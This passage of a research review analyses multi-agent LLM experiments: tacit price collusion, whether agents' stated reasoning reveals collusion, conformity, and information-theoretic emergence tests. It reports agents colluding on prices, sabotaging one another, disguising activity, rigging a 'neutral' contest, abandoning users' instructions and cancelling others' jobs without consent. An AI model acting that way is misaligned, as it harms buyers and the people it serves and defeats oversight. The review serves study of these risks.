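| One patient agent, one that cares only about the current round | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
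| Patient agent and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

The pairs with a Q-learning seller never settled. Their figures are the lower of the two prices in the last round, which makes these pairs look somewhat more competitive than the others. Even so, differences in patience, information or type of algorithm clearly lowered prices, while a difference in model size did not. The larger model held a fairly steady price, and the smaller one experimented for a while before following it.

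These results led Keppo and colleagues to call collusion between AI agents fragile, but their check with another model, GPT-5-mini, makes this less certain. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the Nash price. The markup fell to 36% when one agent cared only about the current round, and to 42% when one could not see its rival's prices. Differences between the agents lowered prices here too, but both kinds of mixed pair still charged more than the joint-profit price, so buyers would hardly have benefited.

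Lee studied markets in which competing firms buy their models from different companies, which is likely to be common in practice. The average collusion score was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across markets with a single model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The particular combination of models mattered more. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, higher than either did alone, while markets with one seller from each of the four companies scored only 0.02. Markets with GPT sellers rarely settled. Most of the individual comparisons are uncertain after correction for multiple tests, but it seems clear that variety alone doesn't protect buyers. A mixed market can contain one model that starts with a high price and others that stay near it.

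This fits the results of Keppo and colleagues better than it first appears, because the differences that lowered prices in their experiment were in agents' goals, information or learning methods. Two models from different companies with the same goal and information may behave much like two models of different sizes. Lee also cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

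Sellers can also become better coordinated over linked runs. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two sellers the same strategic guidance and had a language model rewrite it after each set of market runs. After three rewrites, total profit had not changed significantly, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its joint-profit benchmark. The rewritten guidance recommended, for example, that sellers keep relative discounts stable and avoid identical prices. It also worked in markets with different demand.

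The prompt for the rewriting model prohibited it from turning the guidance into a secret channel. Both sellers still received the same text from a model that had seen both their records. They were more like shops with a common adviser than shops that each learn alone, so we can infer little from the result about what separately optimised sellers would do. The result does suggest that a pricing service with many competing clients could spread coordination among them by improving one shared prompt.

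### What agents write and what their prices show

Unlike older pricing algorithms, language models can write out their reasoning, and reading it might help detect collusion. Asking the model directly is not enough. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied whether agents' written reasoning matches their behaviour. They tested nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of those models in markets with three. All the sellers in a market were copies of the same model. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent saw the previous prices and its total profit, reasoned step by step and chose a price.

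For two sellers, the comparison works as follows. Another language model reads the reasoning and lists each claim that one thing affects another, such as "the competitor's price affects my price". Lee and Park keep a claim if it appears in at least five of the 300 rounds. They then look for the same links in the recorded prices, sales and profits. Their main test asks whether the past values of one series improve the prediction of another beyond what that second series' own past already predicts. (A link of this kind need not be a cause.)

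Suppose an agent's reasoning links its price to its rival's price, its price to its profit, and its sales to its profit. The first two links also appear in the records, but the third does not, and the records contain a fourth link between the agent's price and its sales. Two of the four links appear in both, so the overlap is 0.5. Lee and Park combine this overlap with a check of whether the direction of each shared link agrees. The result is 1 if the reasoning and the records match perfectly.

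They also compare the posture in the agent's reasoning with the posture in its prices. They use a list of key words to classify the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. The price counts as competitive if clearly below the rival's previous price, cooperative if clearly above it, and neutral otherwise. The posture gap is 0 if each category is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and it can rise to 1.

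The table gives the results for two sellers. Lee and Park calculated their collusion scores from benchmark profits of 0.183 and 0.316, which don't fit the price sensitivity of 0.25 that they report. On their scale, sellers at the Nash price would score about 0.30. The scores below use the correct benchmarks, 0.223 and 0.337. This correction doesn't change the order of the models.

| Model | Collusion score | Match of stated and measured links | Posture gap |
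|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.7 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.3 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −1.4 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.7 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.9 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The most collusive models did not have the worst match and the largest posture gap, which is what we would expect if collusion came with misleading reasoning. GPT-5 had the best match of all and still earned more than it would have at the Nash price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive and had a poor match, but its posture gap was among the smallest because it wrote openly about cooperation. Checking for large posture gaps would mostly pick out models that charged too little.

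With three sellers, Sonnet and GPT-5 again had the highest collusion scores, at 0.36 and 0.27, and GPT-5's reasoning again matched its behaviour best. How well a model's reasoning matched its behaviour was not clearly related to its collusion score in either kind of market, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

The posture measure does not reflect the level of prices, so two sellers that both charge 1.92 in every round count as neutral, as do two that both charge 1.47. The test for links works poorly when prices are steady, because a price that hardly moves leaves little variation to predict. Sonnet's price settled within about 20 rounds in a typical three-seller run, which could explain why few of the links in its reasoning appeared in the records.

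Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't serve as the only safeguard, but they show only that a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour is a poor sign of collusion. They did not test whether someone reading the reasoning could guess which markets had high prices, and they accept that an inspector could have recognised the Claude models' cooperation from what the models wrote.

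Lee's four-seller experiment gives a better reason to doubt what agents write about collusion. DeepSeek agents wrote about collusion in 34% of rounds, more than any other model, yet all-DeepSeek markets had fairly low prices. Half of those markets settled near the Nash price, and agents there described tacit collusion just as agents in the higher-priced markets did. GPT agents used such words in only 0.1% of rounds, but all-GPT markets had the highest prices. The Gemini agents whose price was stuck at 3.00 called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although they earned less than they would have at the Nash price.

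The experiments by Fish and colleagues show that an agent's written plan can influence its next price. But the price level also depends on the other sellers, on where prices started and on what each agent does when its plan doesn't cover the situation. An agent can plan to stay competitive, follow that plan by matching its rival's price in every round, and still help keep the price at 1.92.

Prices are better evidence of collusion than words, but they have to be compared with a benchmark. Researchers can calculate the Nash price in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula. A regulator studying a real market would have to estimate demand first, and errors in that estimate could hide collusion or create the appearance of it. Even in the simulated market of Keppo and colleagues, the price with four sellers is 11% or 23% above the benchmark, depending on which Nash price one uses.

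## Which other harmful patterns recur in groups of agents?

Besides keeping prices high, groups of agents have shut a competitor out of a shared resource, followed a majority into error, done the same work twice and sabotaged one another. These patterns have three main causes: incentives that reward the harmful behaviour, agents that sway one another's judgement, and the lack of a procedure for something that no single agent takes care of. A developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. For example, changing incentives with a new fee won't help a team whose agents don't read their messages.

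Words like "alliance" and "sabotage" here describe agents' actions and their results, not any intent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "colluding" and "negotiating" in the same way.

Huang and colleagues built 15 small scenarios to study these patterns and ran most conditions three to ten times. Within each scenario, they kept the task and the agents' roles fixed and changed a feature of the interaction, such as who sees which message, how many agents hold each view or what an action costs. They defined in advance what counts as a failure. They usually scored each run with an indicator outside the team, either a fixed rule or, for written work, GPT-5 as the judge, so an agent couldn't improve the score by reporting that all went well.

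### Capturing a scarce resource

In one scenario, agents A, B and C share a processor. Each has to run a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150 an hour. Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower price, and earns $500 for completing it. At the higher price, the second stage costs $600, which no agent can afford.

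Agents A, B and C queue in that order. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back and may move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B. A never used the move for B, which was already next in line. C later moved A to the front in four trials and B in two. In its written reasoning, A described C as an ally in some trials and in others noted that the move would unsettle competitors with no downside.

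The table shows the result of the rules if no agent uses the move, and the typical orders that Huang and colleagues report with and without a fee for using it.

| Cheap hours | Nobody uses the move | Move is free | Move costs $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | A, stage 1 | A, stage 1 | A, stage 1 |
| 6–12 | B, stage 1 | C, stage 1 | C, stage 1 |
| 12–16 | C, stage 1 (until hour 18) | A, stage 2 | A, stage 2 |
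| 16–20 | unused after hour 18 | C, stage 2 | unused |
| Jobs finished | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The alliance comes from incentives. A can help C finish when the move is free, but has no reason to pay $80 for it once its own job is done.

The rules also limit what the scenario can show about harm. The cheap hours are enough for two jobs at most, so at least one of the three agents can't finish. The alliance shut B out completely, but it also got two jobs finished, the most possible. Huang and colleagues recorded fewer failures with the fee, because they count a run as a failure only if some of the agents use up all the cheap hours. But only one agent finished with the fee, instead of two. A better test of harmful capture would provide enough cheap hours for all three agents.

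Incentives can also draw agents out of their assigned roles. In a simulated warehouse, a picker fetches items and a faster packer ships them. Each operation earns 10 points, and idling loses 0.1 points per second. The packer took over some of the picker's work in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues class this as a failure, but the packer had nothing to pack and was helping with the step it was waiting for.

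### Following a majority

In another scenario, ten agents judge whether a news story about a revolutionary battery is true. The story is false, since the scientists behind it have retracted their paper. Seven agents rely on popular outlets and three on specialist sources. After all ten discuss the story for five rounds, a summary agent gives the verdict. It called the story true in 6 of 10 runs.

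This result is hard to interpret because the experiment used only the seven-to-three split, and the summary agent might also have made mistakes with an even split. In addition, the seven agents' error was built in, because the researchers had designed them to trust popularity.

A second experiment varied which group was in the majority. In its scenario, a new phone overheats because of a software bug. Engineers who have seen the diagnostic logs want to fix the bug, while analysts who have read customer reviews want to slow down the processor. A moderator starts out in favour of one plan and decides after hearing both groups. When the moderator started with the right plan but faced seven analysts and three engineers, it switched to the wrong plan in all four runs. When it started with the wrong plan and faced seven engineers and three analysts, it switched to the right one in three of four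 runs.

Social influence leads models both to make errors and to correct them, so it is difficult to remove only the harmful part. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models with public weights. Each model answered a question alone and then learned that several peers all disagreed with it. When the peers were wrong, models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of open factual questions. Remedies that helped models resist wrong peers also made them less likely to fix their own mistakes when the peers were right.

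A lone dissenter made larger models slightly less likely to accept a group's wrong answer, but did not help smaller ones. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed an agent with seven peers and varied how many of them opposed the wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters accepted it 7.1% of the time with no dissenters, 6.0% with one and 1.3% with three. Models with up to 4 billion parameters accepted it 27.8% of the time with no dissenters and 29.2% with one. Their rate fell to 3.5% only with four dissenters, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority.

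An agent that gives in to the majority may change only its stated answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal activity of four models as they answered questions that depend on an intermediate fact. Agents that adopted the majority's answer often still represented the intermediate fact that supported their own answer. A unanimous team may therefore agree less than it appears to. Conformity also depended heavily on what the prompt included. One small model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't.

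Some experiments use prompts that encourage conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that 55% to 65% of agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40. But the prompt gave the dissenting agents the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in", so their conformity isn't emergent.

Agents that withhold dissent can harm a team as much as agents that give in. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) predicts a team's success from the accuracy of a single agent and the rate at which agents withhold dissent. If that rate is low enough, discussion can lead the team to the right answer even when most agents start out wrong. Otherwise, the team can agree on a wrong answer.

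Anthropic studied a related problem, in which agents hold different facts. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

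The researchers designed every case so that the facts all agents shared would mislead them, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary decisions. The figures also don't show whether the groups failed because of social influence or because they had no procedure for pooling what they knew. One could test this by having each agent list its facts before any agent states a preference. If accuracy then rose to nearly 100%, the lack of a procedure was the main cause.

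### Deferring to a supposed authority

In a medical scenario by Huang and colleagues, one description of an agent's status was enough to reverse the decision. Five agents handle a case of severe pneumonia in turn. One agent adds risk scores, and a guideline agent then recommends the correct combination of drugs. Next, an agent playing a senior doctor with strong biases recommends a single antibiotic. An auditor checks for allergies and dosing errors, and a summary agent writes the final plan.

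In one version, the prompts for the auditor and the summary agent described the doctor as highly experienced, with a note that authorities may be wrong. The final plan followed the doctor in all 10 runs with this description and in none of the 10 without it.

The contrast is too large to be chance, but it was observed in only one pipeline with one wording. It also isn't clear that the failure is collective, because the apparently social influence depends on text that the designers put in the prompts. If a lone agent given both plans and the same description also chose the antibiotic, the failure would be a tendency of the model, and the other agents would have contributed little.

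### Duplicating work and failing to ask

A team also wastes effort when nobody makes sure its members' tasks are distinct. In another scenario, an allocator divides a market report on a new coffee shop among three workers, who write at the same time. GPT-5 scores the overlap in their work from 1 (none) to 10 (nearly identical).

The clearest request names three sections: customers, competitors, and marketing and prices. A moderately ambiguous request asks for a detailed competitor analysis and pricing ideas based on that analysis. The vaguest asks for a market overview and a business strategy. Each request had three runs in which only the allocator saw it and three in which the workers saw it too. All 18 runs contained some overlap, with more when the workers saw the request. The moderately ambiguous request did worst, with scores of 6, 7 and 8 when the workers saw it.

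Huang and colleagues suggest that agents follow clear instructions well and adapt well when they have almost none. When instructions are partial, agents do both, and their adaptations clash with their assigned roles. But the workers in this scenario have little chance to adapt to each other, because they write only once and can't see one another's drafts.

The moderately ambiguous request has two parts for three workers, which explains the overlap more simply than ambiguity does. The allocator could have left one worker idle but gave all of them work, so some tasks had to overlap. The pricing ideas also depend on the competitor analysis, so a worker who has to suggest prices while a colleague is still writing that analysis must repeat some of it. A test of ambiguity alone would need three separate parts in every version. As it stands, the scenario shows that the team lacks a procedure for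 matching workers to tasks and merging what they write.

In another scenario, pipelines of GPT-4o agents received ambiguous requests, and no agent asked for clarification in any of 12 runs. When the same model received such a request on its own, such as to plan a trip to "Springfield", it asked which Springfield the user meant. The first agent in each pipeline failed to ask before it had interacted with any other, so its role, which was to turn requests into itineraries or trading orders, is a likelier cause than the presence of a team. The prompts included no procedure for stopping to ask.

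### Losing meaning between handoffs

In an advertising scenario, an engineer agent reads a technical report and passes its interpretation to a designer agent, which drafts an advertisement. A manager agent polishes the draft without seeing the report. GPT-5 then compares the advertisement with the report and scores the distortion from 1 to 10. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement omits important limits, such as calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools.

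The study used five product reports, with three runs for each. The average score for each product was between 5.7 and 7.3. Of the 61 classified distortions, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, 3 were misrepresentations and 2 were inventions.

The team had no check against the source because the last agent could not make one. But every run used the whole chain, so the scores don't show how much meaning was lost in the handoffs. Advertisements commonly exaggerate and leave out limits, and a lone agent turning the report into an advertisement might do the same. Scoring the text after each handoff and comparing it with a lone agent's advertisement would separate the effect of the handoffs from the effect of writing an advertisement.

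### Colliding in large teams

Anthropic's experiments used newer models, larger teams and more realistic tools. In the 12-hour game project, each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. The researchers compared five models. Besides the prompt that appointed a CEO, they used one that told the agents to form teams and another that also listed which kinds, such as programming or play testing.

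Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared code, and the decline was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. These models' changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The teams apparently lacked a working procedure for resolving conflicts. A lack of named roles does not fully explain the problem, since no prompt helped much.

The games' low quality is weak evidence of bad teamwork, because Anthropic found that current models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. The share of changes that were merged is better evidence of coordination, though a team can also raise that share by avoiding shared work, as the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams mostly did.

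Some collisions happened because the agents were so alike. In an early version of the project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their separate code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents had to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

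Anthropic calls these failures of conformity, but agents that all start at once have had no time to influence one another. They probably made the same choice because they share a model and a prompt. If so, each agent would tend to make that choice even when working alone, and only the resulting collision depends on there being a group. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, so results from a team of identical copies probably overstate the problem.

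Identical reactions are most harmful when agents compete for something limited. In an experiment with job queues, agents with no way to coordinate wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Each agent had an incentive to submit requests more often, and the team had no procedure for taking turns. Incentives alone seem to explain the collusion that Anthropic found in a pricing game. Sellers with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3, and sellers without one still matched prices exactly, as in other repeated markets.

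### Sabotaging one another

Anthropic also gave agents goals that they could not all achieve. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

Whichever model they ran on, agents soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction. They undid that work, blocked one another's access and disguised their own activity. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable models were not always less aggressive, as Mythos agents often locked the others out before they reached a truce.

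In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When Rust won, the other agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

The sabotage meets both conditions for emergence, since no prompt asked for it and a lone agent has no other agent to sabotage. It arose because the agents had incompatible goals and no agreed way to discover the conflict and refer it to a person. The setup made escalation easy by guaranteeing a conflict and giving the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. The results therefore don't show how often deployed agents fight, although Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

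### Adding the missing procedure

Researchers can test whether a team lacks a procedure by adding one and rerunning the task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did this with five newer models, in teams whose members each served a different person. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With an added lead agent told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

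In a second environment, agents book urgent appointments at a full clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The success rate for teams of Opus 5 agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. A coordinator without these instructions reached 84.3%.

In a third environment, agents handle group orders and bookings, and one person in the group has a special request. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of runs, but it had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The researchers then repeated failed runs and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73% of these repeats. They also did so by chance in 46% of repeats without any change, so the block accounts for only 27 percentage points.

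These results are good evidence that missing procedures cause much of the harm, at least in scenarios designed to create competition. But not all harmful behaviour lowers a team's score. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs where this happened usually scored higher. A remedy can also fail when it doesn't fit the problem. Letting only a lead agent complete the group order worked about as well as rerunning the task unchanged, because a lead can also order before reading its messages.

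## How can one test whether a team is more than the sum of its members?

A team's score doesn't show whether its members' actions depended on one another. A more direct test uses information theory to compare how well one member's behaviour predicts the team's next step with how well several members' combined behaviour predicts it. Riedl applied this approach to groups of language-model agents, and the results also show how easily such tests can mislead.

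### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing, X, reduces our uncertainty about another, Y:

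I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y once X is known)

Suppose an agent guesses high and low equally often, but repeats its previous guess in 90% of rounds. Our uncertainty about its next guess is 1 bit if we don't know the previous one and 0.47 bits if we do, so the previous guess provides 0.53 bits of information about the next.

The total information that two sources provide doesn't show whether both are needed. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message alone. If both letters instead contain the same plain message, either one is enough. The two letters together carry the whole message in both cases, so their total information about it is the same.

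Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates these cases. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into redundancy (available from either source), unique information (available from only one) and synergy (available only from both together):

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

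Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, with results X₁ and X₂, and the target Y is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin leaves the target at fifty-fifty, so I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y) are both 0, and there is no redundant or unique information. Knowing both coins determines the target, so together they provide 1 bit of information about it, all of which must be synergy.

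Now suppose the second agent copies the first, and the target is the value they share. Each agent alone provides 1 bit, and both together still provide 1 bit. The second agent adds nothing to the first, so its unique information and the synergy are both 0, and the whole bit is redundancy.

These two cases have clear answers as long as no part can be negative. Most cases don't, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Researchers therefore need an extra rule, usually a definition of redundancy. The simplest, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

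The choice of rule can change the result. If the target is 1 only when both coins land heads, the two coins together provide 0.81 bits about it and each alone provides 0.31. The minimum rule gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Another method, described by Riedl and Rosas, gives 0.31 bits of synergy. It defines synergy as the most one could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either coin. Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best. Some properties researchers want from such a rule contradict each other.

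### Three tests for a team

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built a theory of emergence on this decomposition in *Reconciling emergences*. They call a feature of a system emergent if it helps predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. They proved that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts have synergy about their joint future. They call this "causal emergence", but in observational data the term refers only to prediction.

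Riedl uses three tests based on this theory. Let Xᵢ be agent i's choice in one round and V a quantity that describes the whole team, such as the sum of the choices. A prime marks the value in the next round.

*Emergence capacity* is the synergy that two agents' current choices have about their joint next choices:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′) − redundancy − uniqueᵢ − uniqueⱼ

The *practical criterion* compares the whole with its parts:

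I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

The *triplet test* measures I₃, the information that three agents jointly have about V′, and G₃, which is I₃ minus the information from the most informative pair among them. For a whole group, Riedl takes the median emergence capacity over all pairs and the median I₃ and G₃ over all triplets.

The practical criterion can be negative when agents carry the same information. Suppose three agents always make the same choice, high or low, and repeat it in the next round. The team's current state carries 1 bit about its next state, but so does each agent's. The score is 1 − 3 = −2 bits, because the formula subtracts the same bit three times.

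A negative score does not rule out synergy. Suppose the identical agents also each pick "yes" or "no" at random, except that the number of "yes" picks always stays even or always stays odd from one round to the next. Whether that number is even or odd then gives 1 bit of information about the next round, but no single agent's pick gives any of that information. If V includes both properties, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, although the team has 1 bit of synergy.

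*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. The simplest version of the correction adds back n − 1 times the redundancy that all n agents share. The identical agents then score −2 + 2 = 0 and the agents with the extra picks score −1 + 2 = 1, both correct. In a simulated flock of ten birds flying in a tight circle, the correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. In schools of ten real fish, it raised the score from −0.01 to 0.98.

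A positive score can mislead too. The table gives the results for three teams of three agents, where V is the number of agents that choose high. Each team starts equally often from every combination of choices available to it.

| How the agents behave | Emergence capacity | Practical criterion | I₃ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All make the same choice and repeat it | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the even-or-odd count persists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
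| Each repeats its own choice and ignores the others | 1 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 1 |

The agents in the last row never interact, yet they look emergent on every test. The practical criterion is positive because the total predicts itself perfectly, while one agent reveals little about the total. Emergence capacity is positive because of the minimum rule for redundancy. Each agent provides 1 bit about the pair's future, namely its own next choice. The rule counts this bit as redundancy, although it looks like unique information, and the equations then require 1 bit of synergy. Williams and Beer's original measure gives the same answer, as critics soon pointed out. Riedl used both measures.

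Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found the same problem in random walkers, points that move by random steps. When V is the average position of ten walkers that never interact, observed after 10 and after 20 steps, their formula gives a score of about 0.13 bits on the practical criterion. They suggest calling such an average "statistically autonomous" instead of emergent. V is also a sum for Riedl's agents, so a positive score means little until we know what uncoordinated agents would score.

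### Scrambling the record

To estimate this, Riedl scrambles the record of each run many times and scores every scrambled copy. The p-value is the share of copies that score at least as high as the real run. Riedl uses two kinds of scrambling.

One test breaks the link between agents and their guesses by randomly swapping guesses between agents within each round. Suppose agent A guesses 4 in three successive rounds and agent B guesses 7. After swapping, A might have the guesses 4, 7, 4 and B the guesses 7, 4, 7. The sum is still 11 in every round, but the agents no longer have stable roles. If the score falls, it depended on who made which guess.

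The other breaks the timing between agents. Suppose A tends to guess low just after B has guessed high. If we shift A's guesses by a few rounds, A's own pattern stays intact but no longer lines up with B's. If the score falls, it depended on how the agents' guesses followed one another.

Riedl describes the timing version in two different ways. The main text describes a shift that preserves each agent's own pattern. The appendix describes cutting the whole group's record into short blocks and reordering them, which keeps the agents aligned within a block but interrupts each agent's own pattern.

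Two agents that ignore each other and each repeat their last choice 90% of the time have an emergence capacity of 0.53 bits under the minimum rule. If we shift each agent's record separately, the shifted copies also score about 0.53, so the test correctly finds nothing unusual. If we instead reorder blocks of two rounds, we break half of the links between successive rounds, and the reordered copies score only about 0.14. The test would then wrongly indicate about 0.39 bits of synergy.

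Riedl takes two further precautions against patterns that agents would show without coordinating. The first is to remove each agent's straight-line trend before calculating the scores. The second is to subtract the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a simple search rule and do not try to complement one another.

To find stable roles, Riedl also fits three statistical models, known as mixed models, to each group's guesses:

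- Model 0: guess = average + effect of the round + noise
- Model 1: Model 0 + a constant difference for each agent
- Model 2: Model 1 + a separate trend over time for each agent

If one agent always guesses about two above its equal share and another agent about two below, Model 1 will fit much better than Model 0. If the agents adjust their guesses at different speeds, Model 2 will fit better still. These models use the actual guesses, whereas the information tests first reduce each guess to high or low.

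### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

Riedl gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the sum is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that all respond to the feedback in the same way will keep switching between these guesses. They can reach 55 if five guess 5 and five guess 6, but nobody assigns these roles.

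The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the *plain* condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the *persona* condition, each agent also received a character description, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The *others* condition added an instruction to think about what other agents might guess.

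This last prompt also told agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Complementary guessing in this condition is therefore not emergent, although the prompt did not specify which agents would guess high. Personas could also produce stable differences between agents without any interaction, since a cautious character might guess low even when playing alone. One could check this by giving each agent the same feedback outside a group.

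### What the groups did

Riedl found no significant difference in success between the three conditions, but the groups behaved differently. Groups whose agents differed from one another in stable ways were more common in the persona condition than in the plain condition, and most common in the others condition. I₃ was clearly above its baseline in the others condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) but not in the plain or persona conditions, so the current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only in the others condition.

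But this predictability was mostly redundant. In groups told to think about others, G₃ was about zero, so a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Emergence capacity was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups told to think about others. By this count, the evidence was weakest in the last condition, although Riedl's project page describes "strong, sustained emergence capacity" there. The instruction apparently made groups more predictable and their members more distinct without making synergy more common.

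The result also depends on how one removes the patterns that agents would show anyway. The table lists p-values for emergence capacity from a check in which Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two.

| What the analysis removed first | Plain | Persona | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Behaviour of agents following the simple search rule | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

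The two methods give opposite answers in all three conditions. Riedl prefers the second because it is closer to the task and stricter, and concludes that only the groups told to think about others had synergy beyond simple search. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, because six independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one p-value of 0.025 or lower about 14% of the time.

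Synergy could still help some groups succeed. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds and used them to predict success. Neither predicted success alone, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). This coefficient means that each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl's explanation is that a group needs redundancy to pursue the same goal and synergy to make different contributions to it.

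About 23% of groups finished before round ten and had no such measurement. They were also among the most successful. Riedl gave more weight to similar groups that remained, but judged similarity only by how difficult the target was. If the fast groups coordinated differently for reasons other than difficulty, the weighting would not correct for it.

A *mediation analysis* estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Riedl used one to test whether the instruction to think about others increased synergy and thereby success. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.07 (p = 0.053), which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because Riedl could assign the prompts at random but not the level of synergy, the estimate also relies on the assumption that nothing else influenced both synergy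 and success.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The last column of the table shows the p-values for the practical criterion, pooled across all three conditions.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, others | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
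| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

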